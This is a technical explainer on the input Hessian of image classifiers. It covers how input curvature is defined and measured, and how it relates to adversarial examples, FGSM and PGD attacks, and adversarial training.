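# Input curvature and adversarial robustness: the Hessian with respect to the input, robust training and flat minima

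## What is the Hessian with respect to the input, and which minima does it describe?

The input Hessian of an image classifier is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss with respect to the pixels of an image, with the network's weights held fixed. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves as the image changes. Most of the interest in it comes from adversarial examples, which are images with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier err. If the loss curves steeply upward around an image, a small change to the pixels can increase it a lot. Another line of research studies the curvature of the same loss with respect to the weights, and whether it is better for training to end in a "flat" minimum than in a sharp one. The two matrices are easy to confuse because both are called Hessians and both come from the same function.

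### One loss, two Hessians

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so x holds 3,072 numbers. From x and its weights θ, the network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The usual loss L(θ, x, y) is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The label y is a vector with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

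Training changes the weights θ and keeps the images fixed. At each step, gradient descent computes the derivative of the average loss over the training images with respect to every weight, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The same backward pass can also compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel. These derivatives form the input gradient, ∇ₓL.

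The input Hessian holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights fixed. Each image has its own, and for CIFAR-10 it is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix regardless of the network's size. The weight Hessian holds the second derivatives with respect to the weights, with the data fixed, and researchers usually compute it for the loss averaged over many images.

To see what its eigenvalues mean, take an image x and a small change r. With g for the input gradient and H for the input Hessian,

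L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr.

Suppose r is a step of length t along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ. Then gᵀr is the linear prediction of the change in loss, and the Hessian term adds ½λt² to it. If λ is positive, the loss rises above the linear prediction, and if λ is negative, it falls below it. If λ = 0, the loss is linear in that direction, to second order. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, call the set of eigenvalues the curvature profile. "Input curvature" usually refers to a single number that summarizes this profile, either the largest eigenvalue or the norm of H.

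### The minimum is in the weights

Training minimizes the loss over the weights, not over the images, and the images in the data set are not themselves minima. "A minimum with small input curvature" therefore means a setting of the weights, reached by training, at which the slope of the loss changes little as the image changes. A flat minimum, by contrast, is a setting of the weights with low training loss around which the loss changes little as the *weights* change. This definition has a known weakness, because rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing the classifier.

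The loss can curve very differently in the weights and in the input, as an example from *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) shows. For a single weight θ, a single input x and the squared loss (θx − y)², the second derivative is 2x² with respect to the weight and 2θ² with respect to the input. With θ = 10, x = 0.1 and y = 1, the fit is perfect, the weight curvature is 0.02 and the input curvature is 200. With θ = 0.1, x = 10 and the same y, the fit is still perfect, but the two curvatures swap values. Yao and colleagues conclude that in general the weight Hessian need not have anything to do with robustness to changes of the input. Whether the two are related in real networks therefore has to be tested empirically.

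Their measurements also show that a trained network is at a minimum with respect to its weights but not necessarily its input. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, in batches of 16 images, until it classified every training image correctly. With the same weights, the norm of its input gradient was 0.05 on the training images and 20.41 on the test images. The loss on the test images was still steep in pixel space, and an attacker can follow that slope to increase the loss. Input curvature therefore also varies between images when the weights are fixed, so any single figure for it is an average over some set of images and depends on which set.

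### Attacks and adversarial training

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with the simplest case, a linear score wᵀx. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the score rises most when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. The total rise is εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The rise therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

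The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, applies this recipe to the loss of a network:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attack may make, and its value means little without the norm and pixel scale. Here the norm is the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Goodfellow and colleagues tested classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25. A shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the attacked test images wrong, and a deeper maxout network, which is piecewise linear, got 89.4% wrong. The shallow classifier's logits are exactly linear in the pixels, so a lack of curvature in the logits does not alone protect a classifier.

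FGSM finds the worst change within the budget if the loss is linear there. If the input gradient turns as the image moves, one long step can go astray, and several short ones do better. Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) ),

where α is a small step and Π puts the image back into the allowed region whenever a step has left it. The difference can be enormous. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a normally trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Under FGSM it still classified 38.0% of the images correctly, and under PGD with 20 steps 0.2%. The gradient at the image was evidently a poor guide to the loss a few grey levels away, and a changing gradient is what input curvature measures.

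Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over images, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum, or adversarial loss, is the largest loss within the budget around an image, while the clean loss is the loss at the image itself. In practice no one can compute the adversarial loss exactly, so each training step uses PGD to perturb the images in the batch, computes the weight gradient at the perturbed images, and updates the weights with an ordinary gradient descent step. An earlier version by Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean loss and the loss after FGSM, and it cut a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The PGD version by Mądry and colleagues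 kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in their tests. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) still count adversarial training among the most effective defences.

The min-max problem maximizes the loss over changes to the image and minimizes it over the weights. The result is still a minimum with respect to the weights, but of the adversarial loss rather than the clean loss. Calling this minimum flat is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies which loss is flat there.

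### The input Hessian by the chain rule

The loss depends on the pixels only through the logits, so the chain rule decomposes the input Hessian. The logit Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, with one row per class and one column per pixel.

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the label. The input gradient is therefore

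∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y).

Now differentiate again. Two things on the right-hand side change as the image changes: the probabilities p, and the Jacobian J itself. The derivative of the probabilities with respect to the logits is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which has p_k(1 − p_k) on the diagonal and −p_j p_k off it. The product rule then gives

H = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇ₓ²z_k.

The product of three matrices is the Gauss-Newton term. It contains the curvature that the softmax and the logarithm produce, and it uses only first derivatives of the network. The sum over classes, here called the network term, contains the curvature of the logits themselves. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the same split for any function composed of two others, and the Gauss-Newton term is the whole Hessian if the inner function is linear. *Improving Adversarial Robustness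 of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) derives the split for the weight Hessian and gets the one for the input Hessian by swapping θ and x.

### What changes in a ReLU network

Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU activation, max(0, u), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given image, each unit is either on or off. A small enough change to the image switches none of them, so near that image the whole network is a linear map plus a constant. The second derivatives of the logits are therefore zero, and so is the network term. The exceptions are images that put some unit exactly at its threshold. These have measure zero among all possible images, hence the phrase "almost everywhere".

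Yao and colleagues turned this into a theorem. For a network of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU activations (batch normalisation is allowed too), the input Hessian has no negative eigenvalues almost everywhere. The reason is short. With the network term gone, the curvature along any direction u in pixel space is

uᵀHu = Σ_k p_k s_k² − (Σ_k p_k s_k)², where s = Ju.

The number s_k is the rate at which the logit of class k changes along u, so the right-hand side is the variance of these rates across classes, weighted by each class's probability, and is never negative. In a ReLU network, the loss therefore curves along u to the extent that the logits of plausible classes change at different rates. If all the logits change at the same rate, the loss has no curvature along u.

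A companion proposition bounds the rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, by the number of classes c. This bound can be tightened by one, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so diag(p) − ppᵀ maps the all-ones vector to zero and has rank at most c − 1. (*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) makes the same correction in its rank formulas for the weight Hessian.) On CIFAR-10, at most 9 of the 3,072 eigenvalues are therefore nonzero.

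The matrix is easy to compute with because its rank is so low. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derives the exact Hessian and uses its factored form to compute all eigenvalues and eigenvectors for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, in about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card. But the low rank also makes the matrix difficult to invert. Yao and colleagues tried attacks that multiply the input gradient by the inverse of the input Hessian, and on CIFAR-10 these mostly did worse than plain gradient attacks. Their undefended network kept 15.25% accuracy under FGSM and 29.64% under its second-order counterpart. They partly attribute this to the numerical problems that the low rank causes.

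This does not carry over to the weights. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) points out that in ReLU classifiers the Gauss-Newton form is exact for the input Hessian, but for the weight Hessian it is exact only within each layer's block. For example, with two layers of one weight each, the logit z = w₂w₁x is linear in x, but its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights has zeros on the diagonal and x off it. The eigenvalues of this matrix are x and −x. The network term therefore remains in the weight Hessian and can give it negative eigenvalues. Yao and colleagues found negative eigenvalues when they computed the weight Hessian of trained networks on a single image.

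The theorem also covers only ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Many newer networks use smooth activations such as GELU and Swish, whose second derivative, as Yu and colleagues stress, does not vanish. The input Hessian of those networks also includes the network term and can have negative eigenvalues. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that this term is negligible once the model is confident, because its coefficients p_k − y_k all go to zero when the predicted class is correct. That is true in absolute size, but the entries of diag(p) − ppᵀ go to zero at the same rate, so confidence alone does not make the network term small relative to the Gauss-Newton term. The empirical work they cite supports their claim better, because it finds that the Gauss-Newton term accounts for most of the largest eigenvalues.

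### No negative eigenvalues, and still not convex

A smooth function whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues anywhere is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl and has no separate peaks. The loss of a ReLU network need not be convex in the image, because the theorem leaves out a set of measure zero. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of two step functions, which has second derivative zero almost everywhere but is not convex. A ReLU network can't jump like a step function, but it can have kinks, and a kink is enough to break convexity. For example, with one input x and two classes, two ReLU units can make the correct logit exceed the other by |x|. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−|x|)), which curves upward everywhere except at x = 0, where it has a peak of 0.69. At x = 1 and x = −1 it is 0.31.

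In a ReLU network, the Hessian at a point does not capture the change of slope at the kinks. Yu and colleagues study smooth approximations such as the softplus function, ln(1 + exp(αu))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. Its second derivative has a peak of α/4, which gets higher and narrower as α grows, while the total change of slope stays at 1. In the limit, the entire change occurs at a single point, where the second derivative does not exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues similarly note that the zero Hessian of the logits is a very local property, and they measured curvature over a finite step partly for that reason.

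The theorem means that a strict maximum of the loss can lie only on a kink or at the edge of the attacker's budget, because the loss curves upward or is straight between kinks. This fits what Mądry and colleagues saw when they restarted PGD up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different maxima, which were far apart but had very similar loss values, and the loss dipped along the line between two of them.

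### When is the curvature at a point small?

With the network term gone, only the logit Jacobian and the probabilities are left to determine the input Hessian. With two classes the formula fits on a line. Let p be the probability of the correct class and d the input gradient of the difference between the two logits. Then

H = p(1 − p) ddᵀ,

and its only nonzero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖d‖². There are two ways to make that number small. One is a small ‖d‖, which means that small changes of the pixels hardly move the scores. The other is a p very close to 1. At p = 0.5 the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 and at p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, so the same Jacobian gives about 25 times less curvature at the more confident prediction, without the classifier having become any harder to fool.

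The input gradient in this case is −(1 − p)d, so it is parallel to the only direction in which the loss curves. Singla and colleagues prove a version of this for many classes. As the number of classes grows and the total probability of the wrong classes goes to zero, the input Hessian approaches rank one, with its eigenvector parallel to the input gradient.

Confidence probably affected the input curvature of Yao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, whose input gradients differed so much between training and test images. They trained it until the training loss was 0.001 or lower, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.999 for the correct class. At the same minimum in the weights, the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian was 2.69 on the training images and 200.7 on the test images, about 75 times as large. The logit Jacobian may also differ between the two sets, so confidence may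 not explain the whole gap.

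## How is input curvature measured?

Yao and colleagues found those top eigenvalues without constructing the full input Hessian. For one CIFAR-10 image, the matrix has about 9.4 million entries and takes 38 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, which is manageable for one image but tedious to repeat for thousands. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, the matrix is about 150,000 × 150,000 and takes about 90 gigabytes. Most measurements therefore use only products of the Hessian H with a vector v, because each product Hv has only as many entries as the image.

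### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the input gradient changes as the image moves in the direction v. Double backpropagation computes it in three steps:

1. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient g, and keep the record of the computation.
2. Take the inner product gᵀv, which is a single number.
3. Backpropagate from that number to the pixels.

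The derivative of gᵀv with respect to the pixels is exactly Hv, because v does not depend on them. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives this argument for the weight Hessian, and it also works for the input Hessian when x replaces θ. According to *Taming Curvature* (2026), computing Hv takes roughly as much computation as two backward passes. The time grows linearly with the number of layers, according to *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026).

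*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a study of attacks that tamper with training data, uses a routine that multiplies the Hessian with respect to the input pixels by a vector of 3,072 numbers. In a ReLU network, such a routine returns only the Gauss-Newton part of the product, because automatic differentiation treats the second derivative of a ReLU as zero.

### Power iteration

To find the top eigenvalue, start with a random vector v of length 1 and repeat

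v ← Hv / ‖Hv‖.

Each multiplication stretches the part of v along an eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue grows relative to the others. If the largest eigenvalue is twice the next one, ten steps multiply the ratio between their parts by 1,024. After enough steps, the largest eigenvalue is vᵀHv. *PyHessian* (2019) gives pseudo-code for the same procedure applied to the Hessian with respect to the weights. Yao and colleagues ran the procedure separately for each image and generally stopped when the relative error reached 0.0001. The same loop finds further eigenvalues if each step also removes the directions already found.

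*Taming Curvature* notes that a random starting vector in d dimensions has an alignment of only about 1/√d with the top eigenvector, which is poor when d is large. For a CIFAR-10 image, the alignment is about 0.018. This matters less for the exact input Hessian of a ReLU network than for the weight Hessian, because the first multiplication removes every component of the vector outside a subspace of at most nine dimensions.

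Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which can be negative, as *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) notes for weights. This can also happen with the input Hessian if the activations are smooth. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* uses a second run to find the largest signed eigenvalue. Suppose the eigenvalues are −8, 1 and 5. The first run finds −8. Subtracting −8 from every eigenvalue gives 0, 9 and 13. The second run finds 13, and adding −8 gives 5, the largest eigenvalue. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* uses Lanczos iteration, which gets several eigenvalues from one run by combining the vectors from all its steps instead of keeping only the last.

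### Finite differences

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replaced the second backward pass with a difference between two gradients:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h,

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the image, z is a direction and h is the step size. As h goes to zero, this becomes the exact product, but they kept h finite to capture how the gradient changes over a neighbourhood.

A ReLU example in one dimension shows how much this matters. Take

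ℓ(x) = 0.5x + 3·max(0, x − 1)

at the point x = 0.8. (This leaves out the softmax, which would add some smooth curvature of its own.) The slope is 0.5 to the left of x = 1 and 3.5 to the right. At x = 0.8 the second derivative is exactly zero. A step of h = 0.1 to the right reaches 0.9, where the slope is still 0.5, so the finite difference is also zero. A step of h = 0.5 crosses the kink, and the result is (3.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 6.

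Any step h longer than 0.2 crosses the kink and gives a measured curvature of 3/h. The measured curvature therefore jumps from 0 to almost 15 when h passes 0.2, and falls to 1 by h = 3. These values differ because each is the average rate at which the slope changes over an interval of a different length. They are not the true curvature with numerical error added.

The attacker's budget suggests which interval to use. An attacker who can move x by only 0.1 never reaches the kink, so zero is the right curvature for that budget. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can reach x = 1.3, where the loss is 1.55, but extrapolating from the slope at x = 0.8 gives only 0.65.

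A finite difference also lacks some properties of a matrix product. With a matrix product, reversing z only reverses the sign of the result, but in the example a step of 0.5 to the left gives 0, not −6. Eigenvalues from finite differences therefore describe an average over nearby kinks more than any one matrix, and the limit of nine nonzero eigenvalues no longer applies. If h is very small, the two gradients are almost equal, and rounding error can be larger than their difference.

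Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a step size of h = 1.5, with z of length 1, in the CIFAR-10 training method they based on this difference, but they give no value alongside their curvature profiles. They also state that pixel values lie between 0 and 255. If h is on that scale, a step of length 1.5 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by 0.027 grey levels, about 300 times less than the attack budget of 8 in the same experiments. If the network's inputs were instead scaled to run from 0 to 1, the same h would change each value by 6.9 grey levels, close to the budget. The second reading fits their stated aim much better, but they do not confirm it.

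### The Frobenius norm from random vectors

The top eigenvalue ignores the rest of the curvature profile. The Frobenius norm uses all of it: its square is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. To estimate it, draw the entries of z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

E‖Hz‖² = E[zᵀH²z] = trace(H²) = Σᵢ λᵢ² = ‖H‖_F².

The second equality holds because the entries of z are independent with variance 1, so averaging leaves only the diagonal of H². With at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, H has a Frobenius norm between one and three times its top eigenvalue.

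Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged over 100 random vectors per estimate. The standard error of the squared norm is then about 14% in the worst case, when one eigenvalue dominates. That is precise enough to detect tenfold changes, but not small differences on a single image. A stated h is also hard to interpret without the length of z, because a random z of this kind has a length of about 55 and so moves the image 55 times as far as a z of length 1 would with the same h.

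### Curvature divided by the gradient norm

A robust network usually has small input gradients, and if the whole loss surface shrinks, its Hessian shrinks too. Does a smaller Hessian then mean a straighter loss or only a flatter slope? To separate the two, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, divide one by the other:

C(x) = ‖H‖ / (‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + c).

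Here ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by ten leaves C almost unchanged. If the loss is quadratic and c is negligible, the error of the linear prediction for a step r is at most ½C‖r‖² times the gradient norm.

In their normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a data set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the gradient norm and the Hessian norm were both more than ten times larger on test images than on training images. The ratio C differed by only 2.5%. Srinivas and colleagues leave the reason open, but the two-class formula suggests one. With m for the difference between the two logits and d, as before, for its input gradient,

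∇ℓ = −(1 − p)d and H = (1 − p)(p ddᵀ − ∇²m).

The factor 1 − p makes both the Hessian and the gradient tiny on confidently classified training images, but it cancels in their ratio, C. For a ReLU network, where ∇²m is zero almost everywhere, C = p‖d‖. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 therefore only about doubles C, although it greatly shrinks the Hessian.

The same formula shows that C is limited by its dependence on the scale of the logits. Dividing by the gradient norm removes only the scale of the loss. If every logit is multiplied by ten, the predicted classes stay the same, but d grows tenfold and C grows at least tenfold. Even a classifier with linear logits has a C above zero.

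Srinivas and colleagues needed second derivatives to exist, so their baseline network uses softplus instead of ReLU, with the sharpness parameter set to 1,000. This smooths each kink over an interval of the unit's input a few thousandths wide. Like the finite-difference step h, the sharpness parameter therefore determines how near a kink must be to affect the measured curvature.

### Linearity over the whole budget

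Two other measures skip the Hessian. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the local linearity error as

γ(ε, x) = max over allowed δ of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |.

γ is the largest gap between the actual loss and its linear prediction anywhere within the budget ε, and it has the same units as the loss. Qin and colleagues searched for this maximum with 50 steps of PGD on training images. Such a search can only underestimate γ, and is most likely to do so when the true γ is large, because the loss surface is then so jagged that gradients are a poor guide to the maximum.

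Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compare directions instead. Their gradient alignment is the average of

cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ),

with each entry of η drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. It is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and about 0 if the gradients at the two points are nearly perpendicular. A measurement needs just two gradients per image and no search. But because η is random, the measure describes a typical nearby point and not the worst one. It also ignores the length of the gradient, and the one-dimensional example shows what that can hide:

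| Measure at x = 0.8 | Step or budget 0.1 | Step or budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second derivative at the point | 0 | 0 |
| Second derivative divided by slope | 0 | 0 |
| Finite difference to the right | 0 | 6 |
| Local linearity error γ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gradient alignment | 1 | 1 |

The slope increases sevenfold at the kink but keeps its sign, so the alignment stays at 1. Alignment is more informative for an image with thousands of pixels, because the gradient can change direction in many more ways.

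### The curvature rate

A more recent proposal goes beyond second derivatives. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, looks at how fast the norms of successive input derivatives grow:

λ = lim sup (1/n) log ‖Dⁿf‖ as n → ∞,

where Dⁿf is the n-th derivative. (This λ is not an eigenvalue.) For the wave sin(10x), each derivative is ten times as large as the one before, so λ = log 10. In practice Poschl fits a straight line to log ‖Dⁿf‖ for orders 1 to 4, or 2 to 4 on MNIST, and takes its slope.

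Poschl states that λ = −log R for a function whose Taylor series has radius of convergence R, which would give λ = 0 for 1/(1 − x). But elsewhere in the same paper, Poschl gives λ = +∞ for this function. The definition supports +∞, because the n-th derivative at zero is n!, which grows faster than any exponential. The formula −log R would be correct if the definition divided each derivative by n!.

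The estimate also depends on the highest derivative order included in the fit. On Two Moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, stopping at order 3, 4 or 5 gave λ = 1.39, 1.63 and 1.82. Poschl found values of about 1.5 to 2 for good models on Two Moons and about −3 on MNIST, and attributes the difference to the geometry of the tasks. Some of the difference may come from how the inputs are scaled. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, each further derivative shrinks by another factor of 255, and λ falls by log 255, about 5.5, although the classifier is the same. The paper tests no adversarial attacks and leaves robustness to future work.

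### What a curvature figure has to state

Two curvature values are comparable only if they were measured on the same kind of images (training or test, clean or attacked) and with the same function (loss or logits), step h, length of z, pixel scale and averaging method.

Papers differ in the images they use. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their profiles on 100 random test images, Qin and colleagues measured γ on training images, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured alignment on test images. Using attacked images can also affect the measurement, because an attack often moves an image towards the decision boundary. With two classes, the factor p(1 − p) is largest there, so the curvature can rise even if the logit Jacobian stays the same.

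In a ReLU network, the logits have zero curvature with respect to the input almost everywhere, but the loss can still be curved because the softmax is nonlinear. Srinivas and colleagues argue that bounding the curvature of the logits also bounds that of the loss, because the derivatives of the softmax loss are bounded. This holds only if the slopes of the logits are bounded too. In a classifier with linear logits, for example, the logits have no curvature, but the curvature of the loss can become arbitrarily large as their slopes increase.

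The Hessian's eigenvalues depend on the pixel scale. If x′ = 255x, the gradient with respect to x′ is 255 times smaller and the Hessian is 255² = 65,025 times smaller. Yao and colleagues report an eigenvalue of 200.7 for a test image, probably with pixels between 0 and 1, since their budgets are 0.01 and 0.02. On a scale from 0 to 255, it would be 0.0031. The effect on the loss stays the same because the same change to the image is a longer step on the larger scale. A step of length 0.1 along the top eigenvector adds ½ · 200.7 · 0.1² ≈ 1.0 to the linear prediction. On the larger scale, that step has length 25.5 and adds ½ · 0.0031 · 25.5² ≈ 1.0. The linearity error and the gradient alignment also stay the same if the budget is rescaled with the pixels, but C shrinks by a factor of 255.

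Researchers can average over images before or after computing the Hessian's eigenvalues. If the losses of two images each curve in only one direction, with eigenvalue 10, and the two directions are perpendicular, then the average of the top eigenvalues is 10, but the top eigenvalue of the averaged Hessian is only 5. Yao and colleagues computed eigenvalues image by image, whereas *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* averages the Hessian-vector products over the data set first, to find directions that many images share, such as a pattern planted by an attacker. The image-by-image figure is more relevant to robustness, because an attacker can choose a different direction for every image.

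## Why should low input curvature make a classifier harder to fool?

If the loss rose in a straight line away from an image, an attacker could calculate from its slope how much to change the image before the classifier errs. Upward curvature steepens the slope along the way, so a smaller change is enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem for two classes, assuming the loss near the image is quadratic.

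### The theorem and its proof

Let t be the loss at which the classifier changes its answer. With two classes and cross-entropy, t = log 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss at a probability of one half. For a correctly classified image x, the gap c = t − ℓ(x) is the amount by which the loss has to rise. Let g be the input gradient, H the input Hessian, ν ≥ 0 its top eigenvalue and u the matching eigenvector, with length 1. The smallest fooling perturbation r* is the shortest r for which

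gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr ≥ c.

According to the theorem, its length lies between two bounds:

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1).

The lower bound follows from limiting the effect of a step of length a. The gradient term contributes at most ‖g‖a and the Hessian term at most ½νa², so the step can fool the classifier only if ‖g‖a + ½νa² ≥ c. The left side grows with a, so a must be at least the positive root of ‖g‖a + ½νa² = c, which is the lower bound.

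To get the upper bound, we only need one step that fools the classifier. A step of length a along u, with the sign chosen so that the loss does not fall at first, raises the loss by exactly |gᵀu|a + ½νa². Setting this increase equal to c and taking the positive root gives the length of a step that fools the classifier, so the shortest such step can't be longer.

The quantity 2νc/‖g‖² determines how much curvature affects the lower bound. If it is far below 1, the bound is close to c/‖g‖, the distance if the loss were linear. If it is far above 1, the bound is close to √(2c/ν) and the gradient has little effect, so doubling the bound requires cutting the curvature to a quarter.

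Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, but it is negative and therefore useless when 2νc/‖g‖² exceeds 1. A tighter estimate of the square root would replace the factor 2 with ½.

### When the two bounds meet

The bounds differ only in that one uses ‖g‖ and the other uses |gᵀu|. They are equal if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. The ratio |gᵀu|/‖g‖, here called the alignment, is 1 in that case and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular.

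Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.43 in a normally trained network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average rose to 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, which is a few extra epochs of training on attacked images. A random direction has an alignment of about 0.02. The table shows what the two averages mean for c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1.

| Top eigenvalue ν | Lower bound | Upper bound at alignment 0.43 | Upper bound at alignment 0.90 |
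| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The upper bound is at most the lower bound divided by the alignment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the bounds approximately tight. This is true for the fine-tuned network at any curvature, but for the original network only when the curvature is high.

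All of these distances are Euclidean (ℓ₂), while most attacks in this literature limit the change to each pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image, changing each value by at most ε gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 55ε. A lower bound of R on the Euclidean distance therefore also rules out successful attacks with ε below R/55.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes the quadratic equals the loss all the way to the decision boundary. The one-dimensional loss from the discussion of finite differences, 0.5x + 3·max(0, x − 1), shows how wrong this can be. At x = 0.8 the slope is 0.5 and the second derivative is zero. If the classifier errs once the loss has risen by 1, the theorem gives a distance of 2.0, but the kink at x = 1 makes the true distance 0.46. With the finite-difference curvature of 6, measured over a step of 0.5, the lower bound becomes 0.50. This is much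 closer but still slightly above the true distance, so even a well-chosen step gives only an estimate.

The softmax causes a similar error even without kinks. For two classes with linear logits, let d be the gradient of the difference between the logits. At an image with a probability of 0.99 for the correct class, the logits differ by log 99 ≈ 4.6, so the decision boundary is 4.6/‖d‖ away, but the theorem gives 10.8/‖d‖. Its two bounds agree here because the gradient and the top eigenvector are parallel. At a probability of 0.9, the true distance is 2.2/‖d‖ and the theorem gives 2.7/‖d‖. The loss is very flat where the classifier is confident and curves more on the way to the boundary, and a quadratic fitted at the image leaves out this increase in curvature.

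Working with logits instead of the loss removes this error. Singla et al. (2021) restate the theorem in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* for a classifier with a single logit, where c is the logit's distance from zero. If the logit is linear, the bound is exact at any confidence. They also show that in a two-layer network the Hessian of the logit is a weighted sum over hidden units, with each term proportional to the second derivative of that unit's activation. Activations that bend less should therefore lower the input curvature if the weights stay the same. But training can also change the weights, and they say they do not prove a monotonic link between activation curvature and robustness.

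The theorem also gives a comparison between classifiers with the same c and g but different ν. In a two-class ReLU network, this comparison is impossible with the exact Hessian of the loss, because the gap c depends only on the probability p of the correct class and ν = ‖g‖² · p/(1 − p), so c and g determine ν. Curvature can vary independently if the activations are smooth, if there are more classes, or if the measurement uses a finite step that crosses kinks. Even then, a robust network usually has both a smaller gradient and a smaller Hessian, and the theorem alone doesn't show how much each contributes to robustness.

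### Are networks too linear?

Four years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed nearly the opposite property, linearity. They argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples if the input has many dimensions, whereas others had suspected the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. They pointed out that engineers choose ReLU and maxout units, and tune sigmoid networks to stay in their nearly linear range, because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

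If a score is linear in the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, with an average absolute weight of 0.1, changing each of the 3,072 values by 0.01 can move the score by 3.07. When the score is the difference between two logits, that is enough to overturn a prediction made with 95% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an MNIST image further along the FGSM direction and tracked a maxout network's logits. The logits followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. A second argument came from attacks that transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Such frequent agreement is easier to explain if both models resemble the same linear classifier than if both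 are highly nonlinear. The curvature theorem does not cover this agreement.

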